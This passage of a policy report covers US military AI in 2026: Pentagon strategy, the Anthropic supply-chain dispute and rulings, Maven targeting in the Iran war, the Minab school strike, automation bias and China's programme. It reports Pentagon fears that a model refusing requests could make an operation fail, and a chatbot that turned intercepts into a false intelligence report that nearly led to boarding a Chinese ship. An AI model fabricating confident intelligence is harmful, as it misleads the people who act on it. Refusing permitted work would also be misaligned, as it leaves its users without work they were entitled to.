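Another order created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The board can waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning the department's own rules rather than acts of Congress. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth called it a "barrier removal SWAT team" in a speech at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas. He listed test and evaluation among the areas where the department would now treat barriers as operational risks. It is unclear whether he wanted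 to remove obstacles to testing or saw testing itself as the obstacle.

Other passages express an attitude without ordering anything. Hegseth wrote that officials should weigh risks as if the country were at war, and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not say whether "alignment" meant the alignment of AI systems or agreement between departments, but either way he was telling officials that he would excuse imperfect alignment more readily than delay.

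Hegseth's orders about measurement probably matter more than that sentence. He told the CDAO to track how fast the projects deploy their systems, how much people use them and how they affect missions. Future funding will depend mainly on the figures for use and effect. He did not ask for a measure of how often systems fail, so a manager who delays a release to fix a fault will get little credit for it in the monthly report.

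### Testing and weapons reviews

Hegseth did not repeal any of the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons in the memorandum. The main one is Directive 3000.09, which the department revised in January 2023. It requires the weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, so Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons was stricter than the government's own policy.

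A separate department rule requires lawyers to review every new weapon. Congress also requires by law that a major weapons programme undergo realistic operational testing before it enters full production. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive that law, but the law covers only the largest programmes and may never apply to a cheap drone or a chatbot. Directive 3000.09 is a department rule, so under the memorandum's wording the board could waive it. The deputy secretary already had the power to waive the senior reviews in urgent cases.

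Applying the rules also takes staff. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the office that oversees operational testing by about half. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) describes similar staffing gaps in the division in charge of "responsible AI". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, examined that division in October. Only three of the division's ten posts were filled in February 2026, and by April the department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its own responsible AI plan. Officials told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the empty posts during a reorganisation.

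Some of this neglect predates the rhetoric about an AI race. The department's working council on responsible AI stopped meeting in late 2024, before Hegseth took office, and resumed in August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Military Times that responsible AI and AI that works in operations should be considered the same thing. If he is right, the department is understaffing work it needs for its own purposes, regardless of what China does.

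### GenAI.mil

The most visible result of the strategy so far is GenAI.mil, a website for office work. It opened in December 2025, a month before the memorandum, with Google's Gemini as its first model. The Department of War reported in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* that the site had more than a million users within two months. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* that OpenAI's ChatGPT and Elon Musk's xAI model, Grok, joined at the end of the summer.

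Officials have counted users in different ways. DefenseScoop (2026) quotes Michael as saying in June that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", up from 80,000 users in December. But the Department of War said just over 1.6 million people had used GenAI.mil at all in its first six months. Both figures could be right only if nearly everybody who tried the site came back daily, which is hard to believe. In September Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, spoke of up to two million users a week. The count of "power users" in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) may be a better guide to serious use.

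*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports mixed accounts of GenAI.mil from staff. One official refused to look at any work that the team had not run through AI at least once. Another spent four hours on government systems on work that took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. That official also complained of being unable to build agents on GenAI.mil, although the department says its staff have deployed hundreds of thousands there. Some users may have tools that others lack, or the department may be counting very simple programs as agents.

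Most of this use is probably no more dangerous than office software elsewhere. The risks are greater on classified networks, where the armed forces also use commercial models inside Maven, a decision-support system that Palantir runs for them.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, with "service-like authorities", to speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon still needs legislation from Congress and hopes to establish the command on 1 October 2027. A four-star officer will lead it. Each service will set up its own component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

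For now there is only a preparatory team, Project Agincourt. Owen West, who directs the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, runs it with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL. They will test what Hegseth calls "warfighting acquisition", in which front-line units work directly with companies and control more of the money. The services are also creating career paths for specialists in autonomous warfare.

Hegseth's main justification was the war in Ukraine. He said that no single type of drone had won battles there, and that success depended on a system able to adapt quickly. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* gives the same explanation. A military would have reason to learn this from Ukraine even if China had no drones. The lesson supports fast revision more than it supports removing people from decisions, since human pilots still steer many of Ukraine's drones.

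### What Congress did to the 2027 budget

The money for these plans is in doubt. The funding for drones and AI infrastructure is part of a $350 billion package that the Pentagon wanted Congress to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority. MeriTalk reported that the House Appropriations Committee called this approach "risky and uncoordinated" because it used a one-off bill to pay for things the armed forces buy every year.

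The Senate committee moved nearly $69 billion of the package, about a fifth, into its version of the ordinary budget. This included $3 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and buys drones. The administration had left most of that group's money to reconciliation, according to UA.News' *US Senate subcommittee proposes $1.1 trillion for 2027 defense*, which summarises Breaking Defense's reporting. In early December President Trump insisted that his $1.5 trillion defence total "cannot be cut", but Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* says reconciliation appears to have no way forward. The House and Senate had not agreed on the ordinary budget either, and temporary funding was due to run out on 11 December.

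Congress still takes the rivalry seriously. The Senate Appropriations Committee justified its record budget by the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which it sees as increasingly aligned. It objected to "one-time infusions of cash" because it thinks new technology needs steady funding. The objection still slows the Pentagon, which lacks the money to build most of its planned AI infrastructure.

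### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was an early military supplier. In June 2024 it said it was the first company to put frontier models on the government's classified networks, and in July 2025 it was one of four companies to win Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Harris and Cho's analysis for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. The company had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It considered today's models too unreliable for such weapons, where mistakes would endanger American troops and civilians. It opposed the surveillance as a violation of Americans' rights, however well the software worked.

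On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". His memorandum had given the department until July to add such language to its contracts. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's summary of the later appeal ruling, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

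The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the armed forces and others that depended on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He added that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to write its payroll software. Some defence contractors stopped using the models, while others waited to see what would happen.

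Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, under two laws. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. Meanwhile, US forces kept using Claude in the war with Iran. By 10 September, about a week after the deadline, Michael said that 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had switched months earlier.

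#### The court rulings

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because challenges under the second law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In San Francisco, District Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the first designation and Trump's order on 26 March. The agency that buys for the civilian government then put Claude back on its lists. On 27 August Lin permanently struck down the designation and Hegseth's instruction that contractors stop doing business with the company, finding that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that she called the designation "unlawful retaliation".

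The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains how both rulings can stand. The law in the San Francisco case requires a hostile motive, and the appeals court did not dispute that Anthropic had none. But the majority read the law before it, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, as requiring only a reasonable belief that the product is a risk. Judge Henderson dissented because she thought this law required malice too.

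The courts disagreed about free speech. Lin found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. The appeals court's majority saw a contract dispute in which the department excluded a supplier for refusing a term rather than for its opinions.

Contractors are therefore free to do business with Anthropic again, but they may have to keep Claude out of what they supply to the Pentagon. The department had already told some of them to remove it from certain systems and products. Steptoe notes that the department has still not posted the formal exclusion order it would need for a broad ban, and that some of its demands may go further than the law allows.

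On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had not provided the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 18 November the government asked the full court to refuse, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

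### A supplier that may refuse, a buyer that punishes refusal

The Pentagon's case rests on the fact that a language model, unlike a rifle, can refuse a request, and its maker can object to how a customer uses it. According to the Pentagon's evidence, researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion, quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), describes the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and make an operation fail. There is also a democratic argument for the Pentagon's position, since voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon but have no say over a company's terms of service.

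The Pentagon and Anthropic describe the limits differently. In Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael complains that Anthropic forbids the use of its software for battlefield management and weapons development. The ban he describes is much broader than the two exceptions. The difference may come from older terms, or from arguments about what counts as a fully autonomous weapon. Either way, it helps his case, because a commander can't plan around a limit if supplier and customer cannot agree on what it covers.

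This is a good reason to keep Claude out of combat systems, but a weaker one for making civilian agencies drop it or telling contractors not to use it in their own offices. The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from someone else. Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whether or not there was a dispute. Having several suppliers would give the armed forces some protection if one refused. The slow removal can support either side. It shows how dependent the department had become, but officials who expected Claude to fail in the middle of an operation would probably not have kept using it during a war.

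Seventeen former national security officials made the opposite case in a brief to the D.C. Circuit on 20 October. They included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and Jake Sullivan, a former national security adviser. As MeriTalk reported, they argued that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the department disliked might lead to a designation. They also pointed out that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before he made the formal determination, which suggested to them that he had found his reasons after deciding.

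They identify a pressure missing from the race models, in which a developer cuts safety because a competitor might get ahead. A government that punishes safeguards discourages its own suppliers from being cautious, even when no foreign rival has acted.

So far there is little evidence that the punishment has had this effect. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. But its annual revenue, estimated from current sales, rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May, and Claude became the most popular free iPhone app in the United States the day after the orders of 27 February. A company with that much civilian business can afford to refuse the Pentagon, but a start-up that sells mainly to the armed forces probably could not, and it might drop a safeguard before anyone outside the company knew it existed.

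### What other companies accepted

By 1 May 2026, eight other companies had agreed to supply AI models or services for the Pentagon's classified systems. The news aggregator goargulaainews.web.app (2026) lists them as SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's business but kept some limits. In July it published principles under which its contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance, the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems" and high-stakes automated decisions. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the company wants Congress to legislate on the riskiest military uses. A law would bind every supplier, so the Pentagon could not avoid it by changing vendors.

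OpenAI's limits appear to include both of Anthropic's and add a third, which is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's demand for models without such constraints. Part of the explanation may be that a ban on directing autonomous weapons could still let a model recommend targets to a person or help to design the weapon. OpenAI also says that companies should help to inform decisions about military use, "not make them alone", which may have reassured officials that it would not try to veto an operation. If the contracts do contain these limits, the Pentagon is willing to accept some restrictions, and its dispute with Anthropic was partly about who interprets them.

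### China, domestic politics and vendors

Hegseth used the phrase "AI arms race" in the January memorandum, but its public text does not name China or any other country, referring only to "adversaries" and "the enemy". Other officials are more specific. On 23 September, hours before the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, was due in the United States, Stanley rejected calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament". MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* notes that Trump had also argued that China would benefit from American restrictions.

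Fear of China can explain the hurry to adopt AI, but it explains the treatment of Anthropic far less well, because the 17 former officials who opposed that treatment also cited competition with China. They thought the United States was depriving itself of an advanced supplier, and mentioned the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. If rivalry were the only motive, the obvious course would be to use every good American model for whatever its maker allowed.

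Domestic politics explains more of the severity. In the memorandum, Hegseth put his demand for unrestricted models in the same paragraph as an attack on diversity programmes and "social ideology". During the dispute he accused Anthropic of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "virtue-signaling". Trump's order also covered agencies with no combat role, where a model's refusal could not endanger an operation. Lin's finding of retaliation fits these facts better than the appeals court's description of an ordinary contract dispute, although the majority is right that the department also had a real concern about reliability.

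Some of the strategy has more ordinary purposes and would make sense without a foreign competitor. A second memorandum of 9 January reorganised the department's main data platform, partly so that the Pentagon could get a clean audit in 2028. Stanley says the department is also using AI to speed up contracting.

Several of the people advising the Pentagon sell the technology it wants to buy. Hegseth announced Grok's addition to GenAI.mil in his speech at SpaceX, Musk's company. In September he made Musk a co-director of Project Meridian, a study of future warfare, with Palmer Luckey, whose company Anduril makes autonomous weapons, and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich. Their report on the capabilities the armed forces lack is due on 28 January 2027.

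Musk stands to gain if the Pentagon drops Claude, since Grok gained military users when Claude lost them. He has also called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil". But he would lose a very large customer if the blacklisting seriously damaged Anthropic. According to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing power from SpaceX by 2029, though either side can cancel after early 2027.

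## AI in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran

On 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Claude, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American forces still used Anthropic's tools in the attack, according to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026). The first day's bombing hit more than 1,000 targets and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. It also destroyed an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. That spring, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had produced with a chatbot. AI was clearly a cause of the near-boarding, but its role in the Minab strike is smaller and less certain.

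### How the Maven Smart System works

Much of the AI that US forces used to plan strikes runs inside Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven began in 2017 as a tool for analysts searching drone footage frame by frame for objects that might appear only briefly. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) recounts how Google, the first AI contractor, declined to renew its contract after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest in 2018. Palantir later became the main contractor. Maven now combines more than 150 data sources, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries reporting by Bloomberg.

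For a target that nobody has recorded before, such as a missile launcher on the move, the process runs roughly like this:

1. Maven brings together satellite images, drone video, radar readings, intelligence reports and the positions of friendly forces.
2. Image-recognition software marks things that look like vehicles, weapons or troops.
3. An operator selects one of these detections and turns it into a proposed target.
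4. The software suggests which aircraft or missiles could strike it, taking account of fuel and munitions, and helps staff to rank it against other targets.
5. Analysts, targeting specialists and lawyers review the proposal, and a commander approves or rejects it.
6. A crew launches the weapon.

Analysts usually put a naval base or a barracks on a list of "deliberate" targets long before the war. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, maintains such a list and that the United States has compiled it over decades. For these targets, Maven starts from the existing record of the site, so a mistake in the record will pass into the plan unless somebody checks it.

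Accounts differ on what Claude did inside Maven. Albergotti describes it scanning and summarising documents, while The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* calls it an additional "reasoning layer". The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* makes the strongest claim, that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That claim is hard to reconcile with a target list that took decades to compile. Rather than choosing the targets, Claude may have had the much smaller job of helping staff to rank them or find the files on them.

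Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote on 11 March that humans would always make the final decisions about what to shoot and when. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes the statement, and no public evidence contradicts it. Maven is therefore a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. But by the time a commander sees a proposed target, software and staff have already picked it out of many others, gathered the intelligence that supports striking it and suggested a weapon.

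### The pace of the bombing

The first day's total was ten times what the United States could have managed before Maven, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. After three weeks the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. The Washington Institute reports more than 13,000 targets within 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. The number of available aircraft and missiles also limits bombing, so software is unlikely to explain all of the increase.

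Officials and researchers have given several figures for the time and labour that AI saves:

| Task | Before | With AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing lists of proposed targets | Hours | Several minutes | Los Angeles Times, from people involved in the Minab investigation |
| Getting intelligence to aircrews in flight | 20–30 minutes | 2–3 seconds | The Washington Institute, from the head of Air Force Special Operations Command |
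| Staffing a targeting process | 2,000 people in 2003 | 20 people in a later demonstration | Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco |

None of these figures measures accuracy. In 2024, officers from the Army corps that ran the demonstration told Bloomberg that Maven correctly identified a tank about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. The software may have improved since then, but the Pentagon has not published a comparable figure from the war.

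It has not said how long people spent on each target either. Albergotti's sources describe a human review in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A single team reviewing 1,000 targets in 48 hours without a break would have had just under three minutes for each. Many people presumably shared the work, so the actual time per target could be much longer. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, still considers the time for review "exceedingly small" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

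The speed of the strikes did not bring a quick victory. Cooper said that the United States had achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days, and by July he had reportedly told Washington that his list of targets was mostly exhausted. But in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and the few tankers that entered the Strait of Hormuz. Feldstein thinks leaders had confused the pace of strikes with progress towards winning. If so, the bottleneck that Maven removed was not what kept the United States from achieving its aims.

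### The strike on the school in Minab

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school on the first day of the war. They killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, which US intelligence had identified as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

The Pentagon opened a full investigation in March but had not released its findings by 26 November. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Pete Hegseth's advisers had told staff the findings would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Most of what is known therefore comes from officials who described the investigation to Bloomberg anonymously.

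#### Old data and missing checks

The error began with outdated data. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An intelligence analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system not linked to the main targeting database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and Congress's auditor warned of the deficiencies in 2020.

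Later checks could have caught the mistake. American commanders can request "target vetting", an optional check on whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, but it is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and Project Maven's founding director, told reporters that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He added that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

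The Los Angeles Times reported that Hegseth had also cut the staff of the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and that Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were not mandatory, but they had become routine, and they included mapping the civilians and civilian buildings around a target. Officials could not say whether a review would have raised questions about the school.

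The administration demanded an overwhelming first attack, which left less time to finalise the targets. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Revolutionary Guard's navy was a high-priority target.

#### How much was AI to blame?

The site went into Maven with the wrong label, along with many other candidates, and came out among the recommended targets for the first day. Some Central Command staff also expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information, and investigators did not know why. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target. One person familiar with the work said the feature had already caught some anomalies.

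Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts in March, before the investigation was complete. They argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an ordinary internet search found the school. The officials who spoke in September had been directly involved in the investigation, and they agreed that the data were wrong before AI was involved. They added that some people had trusted the software to do a check it was not designed for. The two accounts are compatible, but the later one is better informed.

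The evidence so far points to old data and human failures to correct it as the main causes, with haste and misplaced trust in Maven as contributing ones. Nothing public shows that Maven or Claude misread an image or chose a school as a target on its own. Whether the strike would have happened without AI is less clear. A slower campaign might have left time for someone to check a recent photograph. But a supposed Revolutionary Guard naval facility might well have been among the first 100 targets, not only the first 1,000, so a slower campaign might have hit it too.

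The duty to verify a target applies whether a mistake comes from a clerk, a database or a machine, so the source of the error does not settle who is legally responsible. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target of the strike, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

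Better software might prevent some strikes of this kind, for example by comparing old target records with public maps. However, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that the first uses of military AI in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Harm increased after AI was introduced, but AI may not be the reason, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017.

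### The near-boarding of a Chinese ship

In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September 2026, Lillis and Cohen (2026) describe how a report circulated across the US military that spring, in the middle of the war, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report caused immediate alarm because the United States had gone to war vowing to keep nuclear weapons out of Iran's hands.

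An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Commanders treated it like any other report and prepared to intercept the ship.

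Two of CNN's sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board the Chinese ship, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). Military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at where the claim had come from, discovered the chatbot's error and called off the operation. The ship continued its voyage.

The whole account rests on four anonymous sources. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command responded to CNN's questions, and a great deal remains unknown:

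- what the ship was really carrying, and where it was going;
- whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one;
- whether the analyst suspected that the answer might be wrong;
- what checks, if any, the report passed before it reached the people planning the operation.

One source said the report "almost started a war", which may be an exaggeration. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and the US Navy followed it for weeks. Inspectors in Saudi Arabia found no such cargo. China was furious, but the dispute remained diplomatic. An armed boarding during a regional war would have been more dangerous than an agreed inspection in port, since a nervous crew or a nearby warship might have opened fire.

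The *Yinhe* case also shows that intelligence agencies can be wrong about a ship without using AI. In 2026, AI seems to have added speed and a misleading appearance of reliability. An analyst who writes up a weak conclusion by hand will often leave signs of doubt, such as a missing reference or a cautious phrase, but a chatbot can produce a fluent, correctly formatted report however weak the evidence is.

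The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* notes that CNN's sources also said similar errors had happened before. Different parts of the government use different AI tools under different rules, with no single standard for checking the output. Checking the underlying source was enough to expose the mistake, so a fairly simple safeguard would have been to do that before the aircraft took off.

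### Automation bias

Psychologists call excessive trust in a machine's output automation bias. People may act on a recommendation they had reason to doubt, or overlook a problem because no machine warned them about it.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested the tendency to follow bad advice in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants in a simulated drone mission saw a rapid series of images, each marked with a symbol as an enemy or a civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. A robot gave an opinion, which was in fact random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

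When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answers in about 58 per cent of cases in the first experiment (135 participants) and about 67 per cent in the second (423 participants). Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent in their initial answers to about 50 per cent, no better than chance, after the robot's advice.

The participants were not soldiers and had only a fleeting memory to check the robot's opinion against, whereas military reviewers have files, colleagues and usually more time. Experience with AI also affects how much people trust it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task. People with very little experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, and those with a little more were the most likely to trust it too much. The effect levelled off among people who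 knew AI well. Many users of GenAI.mil will have the limited experience associated with too much trust, which is a problem for the Pentagon.

Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school with similar findings about ordinary chatbot users. People spent less and less time checking a language model's answers, and relied even on answers they knew were wrong.

At Minab, the staff who expected Maven to flag old information may have assumed the record was sound because Maven gave no warning. In the ship incident, the analyst appears to have trusted a wrong answer. The commanders, by contrast, seem not to have known that a chatbot was involved. They trusted a familiar type of document, and training them to be sceptical of AI would not have helped unless the report had been labelled as AI-generated.

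### Israel's targeting systems in Gaza

Israel had used AI to recommend targets for several years before the war with Iran. Its Gospel system suggests buildings to strike, while Lavender identifies people as suspected militants. *+972 Magazine* published the most detailed account of Lavender in April 2024, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the Gaza war, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers knew Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it would not have been militants.

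The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would comply with international law and the military's own rules. Both sides agree that a person approved the strikes, but they disagree about how much that person checked. Officers with hundreds of names to get through may not have followed the rule requiring an independent examination.

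Lavender's reported errors also differed from the one at Minab because the software itself misclassified people, whereas Maven passed on a wrong label that people had entered in a database years earlier. More careful record-keeping could have saved the school, but it would not by itself correct a model that mistakes civilians for militants.

### Rivalry and the pressure of war

The United States hurried the Minab strike because it planned to cripple Iran's forces before they could hit back. Iran is not a serious competitor in developing AI, and nobody has suggested that the strike was hurried to keep up with Iranian software. Israel's use of Lavender against Hamas, which had no comparable technology, is further evidence that a war can create pressure for quick approvals without an AI race. Rivalry with China also does not readily explain why Hegseth cut the teams that might have reviewed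 the school.

Rivalry helps explain why these tools were so widely available when the war began. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* attributes the military's rapid adoption of AI partly to fears of falling behind China. The Pentagon had made Maven central to its operations within about a year, and Hegseth had prioritised speed in his January memorandum. But the military also had an obvious use for Maven unrelated to China, because analysts had more footage than they could watch.

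Fear of harming its own troops gives a state a reason to be careful, but the people who died at Minab were Iranian civilians. Commanders have a strong reason to make sure that the faster warnings to aircrews work, because those warnings protect Americans. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for AI tools with features that prevent such harm, "so they don't get them".

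In the ship incident, rivalry mattered mainly because the ship was Chinese-owned. The chatbot could have made the same mistake about a Greek vessel, but boarding it would not have risked a clash between two nuclear powers. Distrust of China may also have made the claim easier to believe, though none of CNN's sources said so. The war is probably the better explanation for why commanders launched aircraft before checking the claim, because it gave them a reason to act quickly on a nuclear warning.

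Other states are already adopting similar tools. Central Command has announced a joint military AI task force with the United Arab Emirates, and it has reportedly used a system like Maven to help Saudi Arabia find Houthi targets in Yemen. Iran's side has also used American AI. In September, Anthropic said it had stopped an Iran-linked user who was using Claude, a commercially available model, to build software for tracking US naval forces from public information, including satellite images and the signals that ships and aircraft broadcast.

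## China's programme for AI in its armed forces

China has no record of using military AI in real operations comparable to the American record with Maven, because its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam. The best public evidence comes from notices that PLA units post on open websites when seeking AI systems. American researchers have collected thousands of these notices, which are good evidence of the systems officers want but weaker evidence of the systems they have.

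### "Intelligentised" warfare

Chinese planners describe military modernisation as a move from mechanisation (modern machines) through informatisation (networks and data) to intelligentisation (AI and related technologies). They call the kind of war they expect AI to bring "intelligentised" warfare. The phrase seems to have first appeared officially in the 2019 defence white paper, which described such wars as just beginning to emerge, according to *中国軍が猛進する｢智能化戦争｣と新たに掲げる第3の作戦｢控制戦｣の実態*, an article in the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai. In 2020 the Communist Party's Central Committee made it policy to pursue all three forms of modernisation at once, so a unit that still needs modern vehicles is also supposed to adopt AI.

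No Chinese law or white paper defines the term. The best-known definition comes from Senior Colonel Li Minghai of the National Defence University. He describes an integrated war, fought with intelligentised weapons and matching tactics on land, at sea, in the air and in space, and in the electromagnetic, cyber and "cognitive" domains. The cognitive domain is what people believe and how they decide. Li's definition is broad enough to include a drone swarm, a translation program and a faked video, and PLA units have asked for all of these.

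Two operational concepts help explain what the PLA wants AI for, since both require sorting far more data than a human staff could. In "system destruction warfare", the PLA would paralyse an enemy by striking its sensors, communications and command posts. In "multi-domain precision warfare", it would use AI to find the weak points worth striking.

President Xi Jinping, who also heads the military, told the Politburo on 30 July 2026 that the PLA should "gradually build an intelligent military system" (Varma, 2026, *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*, citing the state news agency Xinhua). Xi also asked for rigorous testing under combat conditions. At least in public, his instructions were more cautious than Pete Hegseth's order to treat delay as the greater risk.

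Writers in the journal *China Military Science* still seem to disagree about how much decision-making to leave to AI. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote there that algorithms should draw up the best plans and AI should automate decisions in real time. Scholars writing in the journal preferred to have people and machines decide together, according to Dmytro Sizov's Ukrainian news report *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (2026).

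### Military-civil fusion

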